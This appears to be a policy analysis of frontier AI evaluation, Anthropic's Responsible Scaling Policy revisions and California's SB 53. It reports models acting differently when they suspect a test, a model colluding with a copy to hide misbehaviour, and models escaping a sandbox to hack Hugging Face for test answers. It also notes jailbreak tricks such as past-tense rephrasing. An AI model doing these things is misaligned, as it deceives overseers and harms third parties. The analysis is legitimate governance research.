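A test also loses validity if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognise an evaluation, and they built a tool to measure how reliably models do so and how recognisable each benchmark is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the ability beyond the most advanced systems, in a study of 37 open models from seven families.

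A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* cites causal evidence from experiments by OpenAI and the research group Apollo, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour and inserting reasoning about being tested reduced it.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models on hazardous tasks from chat to robot control, found less consistent effects. Among episodes with visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of those where they controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't, but the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated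 test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

AISI has tried to make its tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They reported none in three Anthropic models. When they ran tasks from real use through the simulation, models could not reliably tell them from the originals. But models could still recognise, to some extent, the safety-relevant scenarios, which are the ones that matter when testing for sabotage.

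A passing result can therefore be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it might become more worried if future models show much less bad behaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks the usual testing before release can't distinguish real improvement from better concealment, and that doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

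### The international assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of this evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in the real world.

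They trace the gap to three causes. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to, for example because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Even a good benchmark score may not predict how a model behaves in use. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. And no set of tests can cover every way people will use a general-purpose model.

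Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. This supports Anthropic's premise, and the source has no stake in lighter regulation. But the report takes no position on which laws should follow. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting can leave society exposed.

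Its evidence ends in December 2025, and most of what came later in 2026 deepens the problem it describes. Cybersecurity is the main exception.

### Repeatable tests of cyberattack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

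AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems, and did so in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could be chance, but the completion of Cooling Tower also suggests that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better.

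This kind of test has advantages over the laboratory trial. AISI can repeat it on each new model within weeks, at a stated token budget. It counts the steps a model completes, so it yields information even when no model finishes, and a computer can run the attempts without human participants. In July 2026 AISI used its cyber tests to estimate that GLM-5.2, the strongest model it had tested whose weights anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Such comparisons are useful only if results are reasonably consistent from one run to the next.

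Researchers have only partly established how test results relate to real harm. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, so investigators can at least compare test results with actual attacks. They could make the same comparison for an AI-assisted pandemic only after one had happened.

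Cyber tests also become too easy as models improve. Besides its simulated networks, AISI maintains a set of shorter tasks, with human completion times for over a third of them and expert estimates of the times for the rest. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so it can compare them over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. A regulator could use tests like these now, but would have to keep building harder ones.

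### Filters and other safeguards

Knowledge about safeguards is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become harder to get harmful answers out of models, but that users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. In some experiments, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough. Developers therefore combine several safeguards in the hope that one catches what another misses. They can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which research has shown can keep a model from learning about biological threats.

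There is still no reliable figure for the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Developers use red teams, people who try to defeat the safeguards, but the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many attempts they get. A red team that finds no way through may not have looked hard enough. Hong and colleagues tested models with their safety classifiers off, so their trial doesn't measure the remaining risk either. If a developer releases a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards far more easily.

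A developer can use a filter without first proving that its model is dangerous. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. OpenAI followed the same logic in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so OpenAI added safeguards for both. A test can justify a precaution even if it is too uncertain to certify that a model is safe. Someone still has to judge whether the precaution does more good than harm, but that takes less knowledge than setting a pass mark.

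### Practices that are already mature

Some ways of reducing risk hardly depend on AI science. Protecting a model's weights from theft is largely ordinary information security. When AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, it advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already runs Cyber Essentials, a scheme that helps organisations protect themselves against common online threats. Basic measures won't stop every spy agency, but an inspector can check whether a company has taken them without knowing what its model can do.

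Incident reporting also requires a definition of an incident, but no forecast of which incidents will occur. Platforms for reporting AI incidents already exist. METR's assessment of Sol drew on incidents that OpenAI had found by monitoring the model's use inside the company, including the model's attempts to enlist another copy of itself in concealing evidence of misbehaviour. A test before release might not have produced this information.

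Companies in many industries also keep risk registers, which list each risk, its priority, the person responsible and the plan for dealing with it. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the staff who assess models from those who develop them, and making clear who decides what to do about the results. These practices don't require knowing a model's uplift in percentage points.

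Good management doesn't guarantee safety, since a company can keep an excellent risk register and still underestimate a danger. Bengio and colleagues caution that not every established method will suit every AI developer, and they find little evidence so far on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Although it's uncertain how much these practices help, people know how to carry them out, and doing so badly is unlikely to lock the industry into a worse technical method.

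### Four dangers compared

The table sets the four ingredients of a pass mark against the dangers that safety frameworks most often cover.

| Danger | Threat model | Valid test | Repeatable result | Link from score to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, for novices following a known series of steps | Partly: laboratory trials are realistic but simplified, and written tests overstate the help novices get | Not yet: the largest trial had too few successes | Weak: trials leave out obtaining materials and combining the steps |
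| Cyberattack | Yes, and real attacks can inform it | Yes for poorly defended networks, if evaluators check for cheating | Mostly, at a fixed token budget | Partial: unknown for well-defended systems |
| Loss of control | Partly: researchers have scenarios but little experience to check them against | Weak: models may recognise the test | Partly: results can change with the wording and with the model's suspicions | None |
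| Automated AI research | Partly: the route from faster research to catastrophe is uncertain | Weak: coding tests contain broken tasks and models cheat | No: 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours for one model | None |

No row is complete, so Anthropic's premise still holds for numerical pass marks. A legislature that wrote one into law today would be partly guessing even in cybersecurity, and almost entirely guessing in automated AI research. Anthropic's own difficulty in applying its thresholds is consistent with this.

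The immature-science argument is about what the law as a whole should require, so it works only if the science is immature in general. But the probability *q* that a rule requires the right thing is low for a cap on time horizons, considerably higher for a duty to run a simulated network attack, and higher still for access controls on model weights. A legislature that requires only disclosure because *q* is low for the cap also gives up the access controls, which the argument doesn't justify. The premise has to be tested for each rule, and a law could reasonably prescribe security measures, require a cyber test without a fixed pass mark, and require only disclosure on automated research.

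Measurement is best for cyberattacks on poorly defended networks, which ordinary security can do much to prevent. Loss of control could do far more harm, but it is the danger measured worst, and a good test result might mean only that the model detected the test. A legislature therefore can't simply regulate most strictly where measurement is best. If it waited for a valid test before acting on each danger, it would probably act on loss of control last.

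## What Anthropic's own scaling policy shows about fixed requirements

When Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, it wrote down tests, thresholds and safeguards for models that did not exist yet. A legislature that prescribed safeguards would be doing much the same, but it would know less about the models and could not change the text by a board decision. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026 and published reasons for the changes. The RSP therefore provides rare evidence of how well requirements written in advance suit later models, although that evidence comes from Anthropic's own reports.

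### The original design

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the set Anthropic already used, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would require.

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarizes the policy as five commitments. The company would publish a list of abilities too dangerous for ASL-2 safeguards. It would test models for those abilities, and act as if a model had them unless it could show otherwise. It would build the ASL-3 safeguards, and pause training or deployment if they were not ready in time. It would define the tests for the next level up before working with models that needed ASL-3. Its board and outside experts would check that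 it followed the policy. The company had to test whenever a model used four times the computing power of the last one tested, and every three months for its most capable model.

Anthropic also tried to specify in advance which test results would show an intolerable risk. It accepted that these thresholds might be crude or arbitrary because it reasoned that clear commitments "help avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards".

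### The requirements in use

Anthropic published a review of the RSP's first year less than three months after telling California legislators about the ambiguities in its first product launch. The review lists where the company's evaluations did not meet the policy's exact terms. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in the autonomy tests with tasks they thought better, although one reading of the policy required a formal amendment first. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one field were not designed to establish the required buffer, a sixfold margin in scale between the current model and a dangerous one.

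Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. It said the late tests and substituted tasks gave better results than strict compliance would have. But in the case of the missing techniques, the requirement was sound and the company fell short of it.

The table lists six early requirements and the reasons Anthropic gives for changing them in the policy's changelog.

| Early requirement | Anthropic's reason for changing it | Replacement |
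|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing | Every six months (October 2024) |
| Use tests specified in advance | The most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand | A reasoned case that the model is far enough below the threshold (October 2024) |
| Keep a sixfold buffer | The science could not support a precise figure | Informal estimates of how ability will grow (October 2024) |
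| Apply stricter safeguards once a model can replicate on its own | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify ASL-3 | A checkpoint that prompts more testing (October 2024) |
| Define the next level's tests before working with models at the current level | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | A review of all thresholds at each upgrade (March 2025) |
| Secure model weights against most insiders | Insiders add little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses | No protection required against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders (May 2025) |

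The changes to testing are what we would expect if the immature-science argument is right. Anthropic set a numerical requirement, found that nobody could measure whether it was met, and withdrew it. People still disagreed about how much the policy had loosened. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the old version had never specified any evaluation in full detail either.

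The change on insiders is harder to attribute to immature science. Anthropic decided that the requirement was unnecessary, not that it was impossible to measure, and did so in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into operation. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the filters on almost any request) than from theft of the weights. The argument is reasonable and may well be right, but a company that could not secure its weights against its own staff in time would also have had a strong incentive to accept it.

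### Thresholds that nobody could call

Anthropic wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that the capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

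The ambiguity caused fewer problems inside Anthropic than outside it. The threshold still triggered the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic applied as a precaution without proof that a model had crossed it. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, and "we can't rule it out" was too weak for that.

The threshold for automated AI research was harder to apply. Until February 2026, one level, AI R&D-4, covered any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had dealt with them. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and took judgements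 "more subjective than we would like". Because of that doubt, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. In April Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress. If computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain.

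In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. Staff had asked whether it would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic decided that it would not, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic builds the models and had no legislature to persuade, so its three definitions in five months are good evidence that nobody can yet write this threshold well. But the February change also raised the threshold, from a level that Anthropic could barely rule out to one that was much further away.

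### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

As late as March 2025, Anthropic presented the RSP as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 removed that language and the general promise to pause.

The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, when a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

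Version 3.0 also stopped specifying safeguards for levels beyond the next one. It moved the strictest security standards, meant to stop states from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. It no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and it no longer mentions cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment.

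Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, the officer responsible for the policy, the channel for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. By April 2026, it had met two of them, including the launch of experimental security projects. That is some evidence that a company will act on nonbinding goals, though Anthropic chose goals it expected to reach.

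Anthropic still promises to delay models under two conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will hold back its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at the same level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. It defines "highly capable" by the automated-research threshold, so the remaining pause commitment depends on the definition that has given it the most trouble.

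### The claim about 95% of compliance work

In June 2026, Amodei concluded from this experience that under a rigid list, "95% of our compliance efforts" could go to minor requirements and still miss some of the biggest risks. He called this "a very likely outcome".

The figure seems to be more an illustration than a measurement. To support it, Anthropic would have to publish the staff time spent on each requirement and an estimate of how much each one reduced risk, and it has published neither. In May 2024 it reported that around 8% of employees worked in areas related to security, which indicates how much effort a standard can require but not how much was wasted. The company would also be judging in hindsight which requirements had mattered.

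The general pattern has better support. The three-month testing cycle did take time away from improving the tests. Serious risks also emerged that the policy didn't cover. Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems became a separate category only in version 3.0, when Anthropic was already reporting on it outside the policy's formal requirements. And the RSP of July 2026 still has no threshold for cyberattacks, a month after Amodei proposed that the law require outside testing for them. Anthropic may regard most cyberattacks as too limited for a policy concerned with threats to humanity's survival or to the stability of global systems. Even so, its flexible policy omits a danger that Amodei wants the law to cover, so rigidity can't be the only problem.

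### Did the rules misfire, or did they start to bind?

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the thresholds were too ambiguous to support a public case, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher-level requirements alone. It said it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

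Another reason for the rewrite, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could force a very expensive delay. A rule meant to make the company cautious could thus make its risk assessments less honest. Removing the penalty makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but also easier to release the model after admitting it. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, has written about the company's thinking in detail.

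On this account, fixed lists of requirements fail when the people who write them cannot foresee what will matter, so the policy should be able to adapt. The record of the testing rules fits this account well.

Critics draw the opposite lesson. Williams and Freund report that some complained Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was binding without correcting them. Others maintain that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. The broader objection is that if a company can withdraw a commitment once it decides that keeping it would be unwise, the commitment constrains the company only when it already agrees, though the point of committing in advance was to constrain it when it disagreed. It is normal to adjust a test as knowledge improves, but removing the consequence of failing the test changes what kind of policy it is.

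The direction of the changes gives this objection some support. Anthropic has mostly added duties to report, explain and submit to review. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report. But it has narrowed or removed most of the duties that could have stopped a launch. If the requirements had simply been inaccurate, Anthropic would probably have found some of these launch-stopping duties too lenient and tightened them. It did add new capability thresholds in 2024 and 2025, but version 3.0 turned the strictest safeguards attached to them into recommendations.

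This pattern does not prove bad faith, because a policy that began by promising more than anyone could deliver would also loosen over time. Anthropic made the change before any model had forced it to pause, which could be seen as candour or as escaping the commitment before it took effect. Williams and Freund lean towards candour. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception while claiming that the added risk was small, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option. Their view was rather negative at first but became more positive, mainly because of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. But they add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

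Both accounts are probably right about different requirements. The sixfold buffer failed because nobody could calculate it, and a more mature science would help with that. The pause commitment failed mainly because Anthropic did not want to stop while its competitors carried on. That reluctance is an argument for a law that binds everyone, since better tests would not have changed it.

### From one company's policy to a statute

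Anthropic accepts part of this conclusion in the policy. It says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. It rejects fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid" and prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low, which is closer to a performance standard than to a disclosure law. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was not pushing for stronger regulation as hard as its own reasoning implied it should.

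A statute would have the same drafting problems. An agency would probably know less about the models than Anthropic did, so there is no reason to expect it to choose a better buffer than Anthropic's sixfold one. A statute would also make small errors more serious. A company can simply note in its own review that tests finished three days late, but under a law with penalties the delay could be a violation, and developers would put more effort into meeting the letter of the rule. Developers would also still have an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, and fines could strengthen that incentive, unless someone other than the developer did the testing.

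The RSP also contains a requirement that worked. ASL-3 called for strong protection against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and in 2024 Anthropic rewrote the standard to specify the result rather than detailed controls. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers and that it implemented the safeguards at reasonable cost. So a requirement set years ahead can remain workable if it specifies which attackers to stop and leaves the method open. This is again the company's own assessment, but it runs against its interest in showing that fixed requirements fail.

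The comparison is weakest on amendment. Anthropic could rewrite the RSP with its board's approval, but the first revision still took thirteen months, five of them after it had publicly called parts of the policy ambiguous. The four revisions after version 3.0 took less than five months in all. An agency with the power to amend its own rules might not be much slower than Anthropic was with the first revision, though it would struggle to match the later pace. In May 2025, with a model waiting for release, Anthropic decided for itself that ASL-3 need not protect against sophisticated insiders. If an agency had controlled the rule, Anthropic would have had to persuade regulators who had no model to release.

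## What a disclosure law requires and what it has produced

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because only its own policy required it to pause. California's SB 53 makes such policies legally binding, though developers still choose most of the content. The law's first year gives some evidence on whether disclosure works as Anthropic expected, including a serious incident that the reporting rules did not cover.

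### The duties in SB 53

According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 applies as soon as a company starts training a model above the computing threshold, so a developer can't avoid the law by never releasing the model. A company below the $500 million revenue threshold only has to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalty covers only large developers, so unless the state uses some other law, a smaller company risks little by ignoring most of these duties. The whistleblower rules are the exception, because employees can enforce them in court.

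A large developer must also publish a framework that "describes how" it approaches ten subjects. The framework must cover how the developer sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The other subjects are the use of outside assessors, national and international standards, the security of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer would be in breach if it left out outside assessors, but it would probably comply if it wrote that it seldom uses them.

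The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text does not prohibit a developer from weakening its framework just before releasing a model that the old version would have blocked, though the public would see the change within a month. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full document for five years.

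Each new model needs a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These duties begin only when the developer makes the model available to others. For models it uses internally, the developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the amendments.

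Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. Three of the four types of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

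The whistleblower rules are the law's main way of checking whether published statements are true. An employee whose job involves the risk of such incidents may report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger. If the employee later sues for retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The rules therefore give some protection to an engineer who knows that a filter failed far more often than the system card suggests, but not to a contractor who knows the same thing, because the late amendments removed contractors from these rules.

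The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The text has no rule for counting violations, so a prolonged breach could cost considerably more.

### How the 2025 proposal and New York's law differ

The proposal that Anthropic published in July 2025 has the same core as California's SB 53, a public framework and a system card. It could have covered smaller companies, since one of its example thresholds was annual revenue of around $100 million. It also asked developers to certify that they were following their frameworks and made lying about this a violation, to focus enforcement on purposeful misconduct. Under SB 53, failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, even if the company admits it. SB 53 also covers cyberattacks, which the proposal left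 out of its list of required risks, and adds incident reporting, which was not among the proposal's stated core tenets.

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, as enacted, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so New York will have staff assigned to read the frameworks.

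### Two developers, one release

In the earlier example, a developer's model helped novices get further towards a biological weapon, and its filter stopped most but not all dangerous requests. Suppose the developer promises in its framework only to test for biological misuse and then have senior management decide whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks. The framework covers the other subjects in just as little detail. The company runs the test, management approves the release, and the company accurately reports the uplift and the filter's weakness in the system card.

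This release is lawful under SB 53 because the company wrote a framework, published it, followed it and told the truth. The Attorney General could not seek a penalty under the law even if every outside expert thought the release reckless. The RAISE Act as first passed might have blocked the release because it banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but New York dropped that ban from the final law.

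Suppose a competitor with the same model and filter has promised to apply "robust safeguards" to any model that poses a "serious" biological risk. Its red team gets past the filter in four of ten attempts, and it releases the model anyway. If the promise covers this model and the filter isn't robust, the release is unlawful. Good faith is no defence, because SB 53's exemption for good-faith mistakes covers a developer's statements but not its conduct.

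This would be hard to prove because the framework defines neither "robust" nor "serious", so the Attorney General would have to persuade a court of their meaning. The company would answer that a filter which stops most requests is robust, and that an uplift measured in a simulation is not a serious risk. If the company had also announced that it was following its framework, the good-faith exemption would protect that statement as long as the company's reading of the framework was reasonable, and vague wording allows many reasonable readings. If the company had instead promised not to release any model whose filter failed on more than one attempt in twenty, the red team's result would have settled the case.

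The two companies took the same risk with the same model, but only the one that promised more broke the law. A careful lawyer would therefore advise both to make the weaker promise.

Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the binding document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy. Breaking the RSP would presumably not violate the compliance framework, although a materially false statement about the RSP could still be unlawful. To the law's credit, its definition of catastrophic risk seems to have led Anthropic to cover cyberattacks in its binding document, though the RSP still has no threshold for them.

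### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The second case came up in practice within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53. At that risk level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

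OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the report published with the model. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for long periods, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

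On OpenAI's reading, a court would have to decide whether the model could work on its own for long periods, an ability METR later struggled to measure in GPT-5.6 Sol. So a disclosure law doesn't fully avoid the problem of immature science. If a framework contains a threshold that nobody can measure well, the state has to enforce it with the same poor measurements it would use for a rule of its own.

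SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days if its explanation changed the framework's meaning, but not if the explanation only clarified what the framework had always meant. The law does not define the "material modification" that triggers this duty, and the company is the first to judge whether it has made one.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by mid-November 2026, but that doesn't clear OpenAI, since nobody has announced a finding either way.

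### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. The models were in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, might have the test answers, and broke in with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

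According to KQED, the law did not require OpenAI to report any of this, because it covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of evaluation. The law's text is slightly less clear. Its provision on deceptive models doesn't require an injury, and the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer may not cover a test of hacking ability. But the state would also have had to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for not reporting the attack, though it disclosed it anyway.

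One of the late amendments limited certain types of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Immature science does not explain this gap. Reporting a break-in at another company requires no validated test of dangerous ability, and engineers often learn most from near misses, because nobody has to be hurt first. The legislature could have required such reports in 2025 without settling the disputes about evaluation.

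OpenAI accepted much of this. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks eighteen days earlier. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time left to pass anything.

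Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. His office said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California's laws. Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

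Some of the allegations still resemble violations of SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about its monitoring and secure test environments. Bonta may have relied on the older laws for their remedies. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The only remedy in SB 53 for breaking a framework is a capped penalty.

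The complaint also shows how little the state could learn from disclosure. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but his office says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem without answers to its detailed questions. These are the state's allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and that it has published technical and independent reports and dealt constructively with the state.

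### How much the frameworks promise

The value of a duty to follow a framework depends on what the framework contains. Papadatos's low scores for twelve companies come from a joint study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). They made 780 judgements, one for each company on each criterion, and backed them with quotations and reasons. They scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. They also warn that scoring takes subjective judgement and that a company may do more, or less, than its documents promise.

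A company that adopted the best practice already in use among the twelve for each criterion would score 51%. This "peer ceiling" is almost three times the median score of 18%.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 28% | 17% |

The immature-science argument is strongest in the last row. Even the most thorough companies commit to little on analysing risk, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary practices may not exist yet. In governance, where other industries have long experience, some companies have shown that much better commitments are possible, but most have not made them. Appointing a risk executive does not require better biology tests, yet the median score for having a dedicated one was 0%, and seven of the twelve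 companies scored 0% on internal audit.

The wording is often too loose to enforce. Companies tend to write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and they set thresholds using undefined words such as "severe". Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept a commitment. SB 53 uses the frameworks to hold companies to account, but Stelling and colleagues think they may work better as tools for a company's own use.

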